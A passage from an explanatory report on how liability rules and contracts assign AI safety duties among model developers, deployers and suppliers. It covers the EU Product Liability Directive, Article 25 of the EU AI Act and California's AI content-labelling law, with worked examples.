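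In this case, rules for deployers alone lower safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both firms get part of the revenue, some weak rule for deployers will lower safety, as long as costs have this quadratic form and the firms invest only in safety.

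Rules for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer, as in the last row. Without those rules, if the developer added 0.5, the deployer would make more money by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other's investment.

An enforceable contract could have the same effect if the firms could check each other's work. But standard AI contracts assign most safety duties to the deployer and disclaim the developer's, so they look more like the weak rules in the table than like its last row.

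Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in a different model, in which one developer supplies several competing deployers and only the deployers pay for accidents. The developer first invests in safety training, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers can add more training before they compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

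In this model, a deployer adds to the developer's safety work until the total reaches the level most profitable for the deployer. Suppose that level is 100 and the developer provides 40, so the deployer adds 60. A legal minimum of 90 would change nothing. A minimum of 120 would raise the total to at least 120, and the developer wouldn't invest less than before. But if the minimum is too strict, firms may stop using the AI model.

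The developer may still invest too little. Suppose $1 million of extra training would save ten deployers $200,000 each. If the developer can capture only 40 percent of these savings through higher fees, it would earn $800,000, less than the training costs, so it wouldn't do the training even though the industry as a whole would gain a net $1 million.

Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the developer agrees on its share of revenue before it invests, so it keeps that share even if it invests less. In Tsoy's, the developer negotiates after investing and earns less if its AI model is less safe. Tsoy's order seems closer to how developers sell API access, but only if customers can tell how safe an AI model is before they pay for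 it. Neither paper tests its theoretical model on real contracts, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic risks.

Tsoy also considers what happens if a regulator moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. Safety investment and profits stay the same because the developer raises its fees. In the earlier example, removing the cap could move an expected $19,400 of liability a year to the developer (1 percent of $1.94 million), so the annual fee would rise from $60,000 to $79,400.

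But in Tsoy's model, deployers can always pay for their accidents. If the supplier has only $300,000, making the developer liable to the patient means the developer pays costs that the patient used to bear. This is new liability for the industry, which in Tsoy's model increases safety investment if firms can prevent most of the accidents. The developer also negotiates over how much safety work the deployer will do, because it now loses money if the deployer is careless. Developers often lack a reason to enforce safety clauses, and liability to victims could give them one.

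### What contracts can't override in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts judging whether a product is defective consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release.

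The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component makes the whole product defective and the manufacturer chose to build it in or connect it. If the hospital were in Europe, the supplier would be the manufacturer of the discharge software, and the developer could be liable as the maker of a component. When both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, so she could still claim it from the developer if the supplier went bankrupt.

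No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The supplier and the developer can still agree how to split the cost, as far as national law allows. A $60,000 cap might therefore limit what the supplier can recover from the developer, but it couldn't reduce the patient's claim.

The Directive expressly allows one such agreement, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waives its right to recover compensation from that company. "Small" means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting linked companies. The waiver is meant to protect small software companies on the assumption that the component maker is the weaker party, but in AI it is often the stronger one. A large model developer can't use the waiver, and the hospital's supplier, which might qualify as small, gains nothing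 from it because it manufactures the finished product.

The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a wrong dose is bad information rather than defective software. Courts haven't yet settled how the new rules apply to text that a model generates.

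### An American claim against a model supplier

In the United States, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a victim's family could hold companies other than the app's maker liable. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app was defectively designed. Google replied that it was a separate company and hadn't designed or managed the app.

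In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in integrating its models. The judge ruled that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. The judge also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

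Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how the two companies divided the cost, and no court decided whether Google was liable.

The ruling may not help much against a developer that only sells API access. Character.AI's founders had developed chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later hired them back and licensed the company's technology. A developer without such ties could argue that it took no part in designing the deployer's product. Courts may still allow claims against suppliers on other grounds. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

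## The EU AI Act's written agreements between suppliers and providers

Software that screens job applicants, like the product in the Workday case, counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The company that sells it must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep logs and report serious incidents. It can't do all of this alone if other companies supply the AI inside the product, so Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement with them on the information and help they will provide. The requirement doesn't apply yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules.

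### The companies behind a recruitment tool

Suppose a small company, the toolmaker, sells a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants against the job description and produces a shortlist. It builds the tool on a second company's general-purpose assistant. The assistant uses a model that a third company trained, and accesses it through a fourth company's cloud. A bank buys the tool to fill jobs in its branches.

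Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The example therefore has three providers. The model developer provides a general-purpose AI model, roughly the Act's term for a foundation model. The assistant company provides a general-purpose AI system, a multipurpose product built on such a model. The toolmaker provides a high-risk AI system.

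The bank is a deployer, which in the Act means an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The word's usual sense would also include the toolmaker, because the toolmaker builds the model into a product.

The toolmaker has the heaviest duties. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that even a toolmaker that can't inspect the model's inner workings remains legally responsible for the conformity assessment, which checks whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements.

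### How a company becomes a provider by accident

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen:

- The company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The bank would do this if it offered the recruitment tool to other banks under its own brand, although the two companies could divide the duties differently by contract.
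- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Retraining the tool on the bank's own past hiring decisions might qualify.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these could apply even to an organisation that never meant to develop software. Suppose the bank's personnel department pastes 200 CVs into the general-purpose assistant, instead of using the recruitment tool, and asks for the ten best applicants. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that using a general system in a high-risk field would probably change its intended purpose. The bank would then have the same duties as the toolmaker, even though it lacks the toolmaker's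 expertise.

The assistant company would no longer be the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the bank. Under the 2026 amendment, it must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted access for testing.

The company that provides the assistant can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The old text mentioned only that this opt-out released the company from handing over documentation, and the new text adds that it also releases the company from cooperating. Under both versions, the opt-out stops the whole paragraph of the Act from applying, so the amendment mostly removes doubt about whether the duty to cooperate ends too.

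The opt-out protects a company from having to support a use it has forbidden, which seems fair. But the company can opt out by adding one sentence to its terms, and the bank is then left with a provider's duties and no right to help under this paragraph. A usage policy that allows a use on conditions probably isn't clear enough to count as an opt-out. OpenAI's human-review rule, for example, doesn't rule out recruitment tools.

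### What Article 25(4) requires in writing

The toolmaker set out to build a high-risk product, so a different part of the article, Article 25(4), applies. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for that system to make a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, judged by what experts in the field generally accept as current good practice.

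The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list by name. The article exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so the toolmaker can't avoid the requirement by choosing an open-weight model.

The Act doesn't specify what information is necessary. Unlike Article 28 of the GDPR, Article 25(4) doesn't list the contract's terms or expressly require a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The assistant company could therefore promise to help the toolmaker without a promise of help from the model developer.

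### The documentation that comes with a model

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act separately requires model developers to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models. Annex XII lists the contents of this documentation, which Punzi and colleagues describe as high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data.

A longer list, in Annex XI, includes the training methods and the reasons for important design choices. Developers owe that material only to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, and to national authorities. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard documentation form that largely keeps the same division between recipients. The toolmaker might learn a model's intended purpose and known limitations from the form, but not whether or how the developer tested the model on CVs.

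Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to find out what evidence the provider of a recruitment system would need. They broke the Act's requirements for high-risk systems down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the provider can see every step the system takes to compute a score, including steps in other companies' components.

The toolmaker can answer some of these questions by experiment, even with a closed model. It can delete one part of a CV and see how the score changes, or compare made-up applicants from different groups. If it had the model's weights, it could also analyse which features influenced the score. But the researchers haven't yet tested their questions on companies that run such a system. Their work shows how much the law seems to require, but not how often suppliers refuse to provide it.

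The documentation may not reach the toolmaker. The obvious recipient is the assistant company, which built the model into its product. The toolmaker built on the assistant, so it will probably have to ask the assistant company for whatever that company received.

### What the toolmaker needs from each supplier

Schnurr works through the main high-risk duties and proposes what suppliers might share for each. The table applies those proposals to the recruitment tool.

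| Duty | From the assistant company | From the model developer | From the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The assistant's intended purpose, its safeguards and the risks it was tested for | Known risks, such as bias against some groups, and what the developer did about them | Security risks, and any tools it adds that affect the model's output |
| Accuracy | How reliably the assistant extracts facts from documents, and when it fails | Performance by language and type of task, how the developer measured it, and notice of updates | Which version of the model is running, and notice before that changes |
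| Logs | A record of requests and answers | Whether it keeps logs, and access to them after a suspected failure | Access to logs on its servers |
| Incident reports | Similar failures at other customers | Failures in other products that use the model, and corrections | Breaches and faults that may have affected the tool |

An average accuracy figure wouldn't be enough. Suppose the tool scores 10,000 applicants a month, 2,000 of whom send CVs in Polish. A model update then causes it to misread employment dates in 5 percent of the Polish CVs. That gives 100 people a month a wrong score, but lowers the tool's overall accuracy by only one percentage point. If the toolmaker tests each language every three months, the error could affect 300 people before anyone finds it. A week's notice of the update would let the toolmaker test the new version first.

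A good agreement would require the supplier to provide information both unprompted and on request. The supplier has to send notice of an update unprompted, because the toolmaker can't ask about an update it doesn't know is coming. Schnurr calls this an information push. When an applicant complains about a score, the toolmaker knows which records it needs and can request them, which Schnurr calls a pull.

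Logs are harder to share. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the provider has to keep only the logs under its control. A toolmaker that reaches the model through other companies' servers typically can't see the logs there, so it could meet its record-keeping duty and still be unable to tell whether an error came from the assistant or the model.

The bank and its applicants also depend on this information. Punzi and colleagues note that a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision. The bank must provide that explanation, but it knows only what the toolmaker has told it, and the toolmaker knows only what it has learned from its suppliers.

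After a serious incident, the toolmaker must notify the authorities and investigate. The Act's section on incidents doesn't require suppliers to cooperate with the investigation, so Schnurr concludes that any such duty has to come from Article 25(4). If the agreement doesn't cover incidents, the toolmaker may have to negotiate for help after the harm has happened. The agreement should also let the toolmaker report failures to the model developer, which can then warn other customers.

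### Separate agreements or a chain

Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. Read literally, it seems to require the toolmaker to sign agreements with the assistant company, the cloud company and the model developer. Schnurr calls this a bilateral information flow and prefers a chain, in which the toolmaker signs only with the assistant company, which gets what it needs from its own suppliers.

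A chain of contracts needs far fewer agreements than having each toolmaker contract with every supplier. Suppose 500 toolmakers use the same assistant, which relies on ten suppliers. If each toolmaker signed separate agreements with the assistant company and all ten suppliers, there would be 5,500 contracts. A chain would require 510, with the assistant company signing one with each toolmaker and one with each supplier. The assistant company also knows who its suppliers are, which the toolmakers may not.

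The suppliers may not know about the toolmaker either. AI agents make this more likely because they choose services while they work. The recruitment tool might use a web search to check whether an applicant's former employer exists. The search company would then influence a high-risk system without knowing it, and it could hardly have signed an agreement beforehand. The Act's exemption probably wouldn't cover the search company, since a service can be free to use without being open source. Gardhouse and colleagues see a more general problem in the Act's assumption that companies can define a system's boundaries and everyone's roles when they put it into use.

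Schnurr therefore proposes that a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the high-risk provider "concerning that system". Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, but the exclusion wouldn't protect a supplier with such a contract if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or otherwise knew about and accepted the use. A supplier would have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific duty under the Act.

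The limit on requests is meant to reduce the number of questions model developers must answer. If 2,000 high-risk providers each sent a developer 50 of the 488 questions, the developer would receive 100,000 questions. A public document that answered 40 of the 50 would reduce that to 20,000. Schnurr also worries that suppliers facing vague or excessive demands will refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

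Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series. They aren't responsible for its conclusions, but Microsoft, for one, has an interest in them. It sells an assistant and cloud access to other companies' models, so it could often be a supplier that has no direct contract with the high-risk provider.

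### The proposal applied to the recruitment tool

| Supplier | If the toolmaker needs an agreement with everyone | Under Schnurr's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant company | Written agreement | Written agreement |
| Cloud | Written agreement | Helps only as far as its contract with the assistant company requires |
| Model developer | Written agreement | Owes its standard documentation, plus whatever its own customers have negotiated |
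| Search service | Written agreement, though it may not know the tool exists | No duty |

The proposal's result is sensible for the search service but poor for the model developer. The model probably has more influence on applicants' scores than any other component, and Schnurr suggests elsewhere in the paper that a provider should be able to ask for more information about components that affect the risk more. Yet the developer would have no duty under Article 25(4) to answer the toolmaker, because the two have no contract.

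The assistant company would have to get the answers from the developer instead, but Article 25(4) doesn't cover their contract either, because the assistant isn't a high-risk system. A company as large as Microsoft could probably negotiate for the information. A start-up on standard terms might receive only the Annex XII documentation, and couldn't answer questions the documentation doesn't cover. The toolmaker would then have a valid agreement with a company that doesn't know the answer, like the phone company whose assembler couldn't name the smelter.

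Schnurr recognises that Article 25(4) largely leaves out these earlier links and asks for guidance on them. One solution would be to require developers of general-purpose models to answer necessary questions that their customers forward from high-risk providers. There are few such developers, and the Act already regulates them. The rule would not apply to search services and other ordinary suppliers.

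Buying access directly from the model developer might not solve the toolmaker's problem either. If the toolmaker signs up online and accepts standard terms, the developer could argue that their contract doesn't concern any particular recruitment system. That argument would be weak if the developer advertised its model to makers of recruitment software, but stronger if its terms excluded high-risk uses and it knew nothing about the tool. The toolmaker should therefore describe its product to the developer in writing before signing.

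### Trade secrets

Even a willing supplier may not want to reveal everything. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets when a company hands over information under paragraphs 2 and 3, but it doesn't mention the written agreements in paragraph 4. The Act's preamble does cover those agreements, stating that suppliers shouldn't have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. That protection could cover source code and model weights, and suppliers may also regard detailed performance results as sensitive.

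Schnurr suggests that how a supplier discloses information should depend on how sensitive it is. A supplier could publish general facts, share test results with the provider of the high-risk system under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide for disclosure to a regulator or third party, because under it the supplier owes its duty to the provider. Schnurr thinks contracts could bring in a third party, but that sending information to a regulator instead of the provider would need official guidance.

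A third party could confirm, for instance, that the model developer had tested its model for bias on Polish CVs, without revealing the test. That would help the toolmaker show that it had chosen its supplier carefully. It would do less to prevent errors, because the toolmaker still wouldn't know which kinds of CV caused them. The Gujarat trial also suggests that the supplier shouldn't choose and pay the third party.

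### Companies that modify a model

Another company may change the model before it reaches the toolmaker. Suppose a data company fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, here 500,000 CVs, and then sells the new version to the toolmaker.

The data company might become the provider of a general-purpose model and take on a provider's documentation duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Fine-tuning that used 1 percent of the original computing power would take 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 3 percent of the threshold.

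*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Most of the low-cost improvements in that research raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have. The paper also cites a study which found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The computing power used for a modification is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the risk.

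One advantage of the threshold is that it leaves small companies alone. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023, and no regulator could closely supervise that many. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, though they note that it is hard to prove what role the modification played.

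They compare three ways to handle the risk. Regulators could impose duties directly on companies that modify models, such as testing the new version and updating its documentation. Regulators could then intervene directly, but a small company may lack the access or information to find the risks. Regulators could also make the original developer responsible for limiting dangerous modifications, for example by monitoring fine-tuning on its servers or banning certain changes in its licence. This would keep the number of regulated companies low, but developers can't foresee every modification, and bans in open-weight licences are hard to enforce. The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify when victims can sue, but these may not give companies enough reason to act.

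Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance and covering the risks of modification in any rules for developers. They would add duties for companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This risk-based test seems more sensible than relying on computing power alone, although companies would be less certain whether it covers them.

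Article 25(4) already fills part of the gap for the recruitment tool. The data company supplies an AI model directly to the toolmaker, so the two need a written agreement even if the fine-tuning took little computing power. If the data company sold its model to someone writing advertisements, Article 25(4) wouldn't normally apply.

### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU delayed them with an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The recruitment tool falls under the earlier date because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes it.

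The EU didn't postpone the model developers' documentation duty in the same way. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. So for 16 months, the AI Office can act against a developer that withholds its standard documentation, but the toolmaker can't yet rely on Article 25(4) to get anything more.

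The toolmaker still has a reason to negotiate now. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 would run for two years after the high-risk rules begin. If it doesn't cover logs or incidents, the toolmaker will have to renegotiate it, probably when many other companies are asking the same suppliers for help. Schnurr reports that providers are already asking suppliers to clarify what they will do.

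Suppliers and providers have little official guidance on these agreements. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. But the draft guidelines it released in May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk, as Duball explains in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

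Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. In November 2026, Punzi and colleagues reported that it hadn't yet done so. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* provides model terms for sharing data and standard clauses for cloud contracts. For an AI agreement, the toolmaker could adapt clauses that a group of public buyers drafted with the Commission's support, or sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law.

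Model terms would save the toolmaker legal fees and give it a neutral text to propose, but the assistant company could still insist on its own terms. Suppose the toolmaker pays the assistant company €30,000 a year, and a full set of test results, notices and log access would cost €200,000 to prepare. The assistant company would rather lose this customer than do the work. If 40 toolmakers asked for the same package, they would bring in €1.2 million a year, which would give the company good reason to prepare it. Model terms could help by getting customers to ask for the same things.

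## California's required licence term on AI content labels

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to sign an agreement with the provider of a high-risk system but lets the parties decide most of its terms. California went further and prescribed a specific term. From 2 August 2026, a large AI company that licensed its system to another firm had to include a contract term requiring the firm to keep the system's ability to label generated images, video and audio. The state replaced this rule on 30 September and now relies mainly on duties that bind licensees directly.

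### The label and the clause

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942. It originally applied to "covered providers", companies that produce a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

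The Act requires a hidden label, called a latent disclosure, in every image, video or audio clip that a covered provider's system creates. The label contains the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer the public a free tool for checking whether its system made a given image or clip. If someone posts a generated photo of a flooded town, a reporter can upload it to the tool and see which system made it and when, provided the label is still there.

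Under the original rules in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider that licensed its system had to "require by contract that the licensee maintain the system's capability" to add the label. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this capability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

A provider that broke these rules owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a new violation. The state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue to collect the penalty. If a licensee kept using the system after losing its licence, these officials could ask a court to order it to stop and to pay their legal fees.

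A provider under this rule had to cut off a licensee once it knew about a breach, whereas OpenAI could choose whether to suspend FoloToy. The clause also reached app makers with fewer than a million users, which had no labelling duty of their own. But the Act didn't require licensees to impose the same term on their own customers, whereas the GDPR requires processors to pass their data protection obligations on to subprocessors.

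### What changed in September

The new law, SB 1000, took effect as soon as the governor signed it. The table compares the original rules with the enacted text posted on CalMatters (2026).

| | 2 August to 30 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a covered provider | Producers of systems with over a million monthly users | Producers of systems of any size |
| When granting a licence | The provider puts the labelling promise in the contract | The provider notifies the licensee of its duties under the Act |
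| When the provider learns of a breach | It revokes the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, it ends the licensee's permission or sends a notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop after losing the licence | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop, and report back |
| If the licensee doesn't | Officials can seek a court order | The provider reports it to the Attorney General |

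Without the user threshold, the contract term matters less. A small app maker may now be a covered provider itself, in which case the state can sue it for leaving out labels, whatever its licence requires. It is covered only if it "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system. An app maker that modifies a licensed image generator probably does, but one that only adds an interface to someone else's generator may not.

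SB 1000 also stops lawsuits filed before it took effect if the conduct at issue doesn't violate the new version. A provider sued only for leaving the labelling promise out of its contracts could therefore have the case dismissed.

Lawmakers had considered keeping the contract term but shortening its 96-hour deadline. One draft set it at 48 hours, according to the California Legislature, and the June draft set it at 72. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs objected to compulsory licence revocation. They argued that open-source licences are irrevocable so that developers can safely build on each other's work, and that the Act already covered anyone who modified and deployed a system. They preferred the approach in an EU code of practice, under which open-source developers only have to tell users about good labelling practice in their documentation.

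Kühn (2026) replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, published on the website of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that supports free software. Kühn argued that none of the widely used generative AI systems is open source, and that the coalition hadn't named one that the rule would block. Kühn also noted that licences such as MIT let people who pass software on add their own terms, and that the GPL already ends for anyone who violates it. The first argument is stronger for large commercial services than for the small models that SB 1000 also covers. The points about licences suggest that lawyers could have made revocation work, though a developer who added the term would no longer be offering a model for unrestricted use.

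The enacted version is a compromise under which providers can still revoke a licence, but can also give the licensee a chance to fix the problem. The latter option suits open-source developers who can't revoke their licences.

### One breach, hour by hour

Suppose an app maker licenses an image generator, runs it on its own servers, and removes the labelling step because users want pictures that pass as real photographs. The app produces 20,000 images a day.

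Two weeks later, a researcher downloads some images straight from the app, finds no labels and emails the provider. The provider's staff repeat the test and, two days after the email, confirm that the app maker changed the system. The time limit runs from that confirmation if a court accepts that the provider didn't know earlier.

| Hours since the provider knew | Under the original Act | Under SB 1000 |
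|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence | The provider has 72 hours to cut off the app maker or send a notice |
| 72 | The provider has 24 hours left | The provider sends a notice at the last moment |
| 96 | The provider revokes the licence, and the app maker must stop | The app maker has 72 hours left |
| 168 | An app maker that is still running the system has been in breach for three days | The app maker must have fixed the system or stopped, and reported back |
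| Later | Officials can ask for a court order | Without a satisfactory report, the provider must inform the Attorney General, but the Act sets no deadline |

The new procedure can take three days longer, which would add 60,000 unlabelled images. But the app had already produced 320,000 in the 16 days before the deadline period began. If the provider tested the app once a week, it would find the change after three and a half days on average, by which time the app would have produced about 70,000. Weekly testing would therefore prevent about 250,000 unlabelled images, roughly four times as many as going back to the old deadline.

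### Checking the label from outside

Outsiders can check for a label more easily than for human review or most other duties in usage policies, because anyone can put an app's images through the provider's tool. The tool must accept uploads and links and allow automated use by other software, so a consumer group could test hundreds of apps. Suppose an honest developer's app fails to label 20 percent of images, with each failure independent of the others. Ten unlabelled images in a row would then occur by chance only about once in 10 million tests (0.2<sup>10</sup>).

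The images have to come directly from the app, because labels often disappear later. Common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can remove watermarks fairly easily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). A missing label on a picture from social media is therefore weak evidence against the app that made it. Labels can also be misleading when present, because someone can feed a real photograph into a generator and get back the same picture labelled as AI-generated.

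WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that works on video and audio evidence, explained part of the problem in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker. Content Credentials, the most common labelling technology, tie a signed record to the exact contents of a file. Cropping the picture or saving it in another format breaks that tie. WITNESS examined labels on major platforms and found that among the most common ways they were lost was a break of this kind with no new label added afterwards. The letter and the committee's analysis both show that labels can be lost, but neither gives the share that survive ordinary sharing.

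WITNESS proposed that a provider's system should add a new label, linked to the original, whenever it makes a small edit such as a crop. The enacted text doesn't include this. It requires a label to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but the whole labelling duty applies only where technically feasible. A provider could argue that no available label meets that standard.

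An outsider who finds unlabelled images may also not know whom to tell. If the tool works by reading labels, it can't identify which system generated an unlabelled image. The researcher in the example would have to find out another way whose system the app uses, and AI companies' contracts can restrict what their customers disclose about that.

### The advantage of not knowing

A provider has to act only if it "knows" that an "identifiable" licensee has changed the system, and the Act expressly doesn't require it to monitor or investigate licensees. A provider therefore spends less if it doesn't look for violations. Suppose ten of a provider's 500 licensees remove the label in a given year, and outsiders report two of them. If each case costs the provider $20,000 in staff time and lost business, waiting for reports costs it $40,000. Finding and acting on all ten would cost $200,000 plus the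 cost of the search, with no legal benefit to the provider.

Providers have a fair argument against a broad duty to monitor. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that an earlier draft placed "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers", and asked for an exemption for sales to businesses. A provider may have no access to a licensee's servers, and inspecting them could expose customers' private pictures. But labels appear in the output, so a provider could test an app without seeing customers' images. The Act could require providers to test a random sample of their licensees' public apps every few months. It could also start a provider's deadline to act when it receives a credible report, so that the provider couldn't delay the deadline by not reading the report.

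Lack of information is less of a problem for the licensee. It receives a system that already adds labels, so it usually only has to leave that feature on, and the provider must tell it about its duties when granting the licence. Like the equipment rule for oil tankers, the duty is specific and easy to check.

The licensing rules apply when a licensee has modified the system, and that wording leaves one fairly obvious way around them. An app maker could leave the generator untouched, use separate software to strip the label from each finished image, and argue that the system still complies. If the app maker is a covered provider, the state might answer that the whole app is a generative AI system that fails to label its images, but a court would have to decide.

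### Is $5,000 a day enough?

Under the original Act, the fine of $5,000 a day was not always large enough to give a provider a financial reason to cut off a licensee. A year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, so a provider that earned more than that from the licensee would profit from keeping it even if a fine were certain, leaving aside damage to the provider's reputation. SB 1000 makes this conflict less likely because the provider can send a notice and keep the licensee if the licensee restores the label.

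The softer rule also deters the licensee less. In the example, the app maker loses its label-free version after 23 days but keeps its licence. If removing the label earned it an extra $1,000 a day, it would have made $23,000. Assuming it counts as a covered provider, it could owe $115,000 for those 23 days, so removing the label is profitable if the chance of a lawsuit is below 20 percent. The Act also doesn't require a harsher response if the app maker removes the label again.

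WITNESS had asked the legislature to keep compulsory termination, arguing that once a licensee has changed the system, ending the licence is the only way to stop it from operating without labels. The group also warned that if only some AI images carry labels, people will learn that labels aren't reliable. Termination works well if the generator runs on the provider's servers, but if the licensee has its own copy, the provider has to rely on the Attorney General to sue the licensee.

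### Hosting sites and social media from 2027

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also bars sites that offer AI models for download, such as Hugging Face, from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the required labels. If someone removes the labelling from an image generator and uploads the new version, the site must take it down once it learns of the change. That stops new downloads from the site, even if the original developer can't identify the person who made the change.

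The ban doesn't affect copies that people already have, and a host that never tests its models may not "know" that one lacks labels. The Act also doesn't explain how a host should judge a file of model weights, which may not add a label by itself because separate software often does this after the model has produced the image. The penalty may also be small, because the rule that counts each day as a new violation covers providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices but doesn't mention hosting sites. Unless a site also qualifies as a large online platform, it could argue that leaving a model up for a year is one violation, with a $5,000 penalty.

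From the same date, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users must detect labels that follow widely adopted standards and show users what the labels contain. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip a label, which should reduce the loss of labels that WITNESS found on platforms. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the protections signed on 30 September.

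### Duties that leave a visible trace

The Act doesn't cover the discharge software in the hospital example because the software produces text, and the committee found labelling standards for text much less developed. But a developer could similarly impose a duty whose breach is visible in the output. Its contract could require every discharge sheet to carry the name of the nurse who reviewed it and the time of the review. A patient could then report a missing name, even if the developer had no access to the hospital's records. The name would be weaker evidence than a label, though, because a nurse can sign a sheet without reading it.

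## US government contracts: clauses that bind the AI supplier

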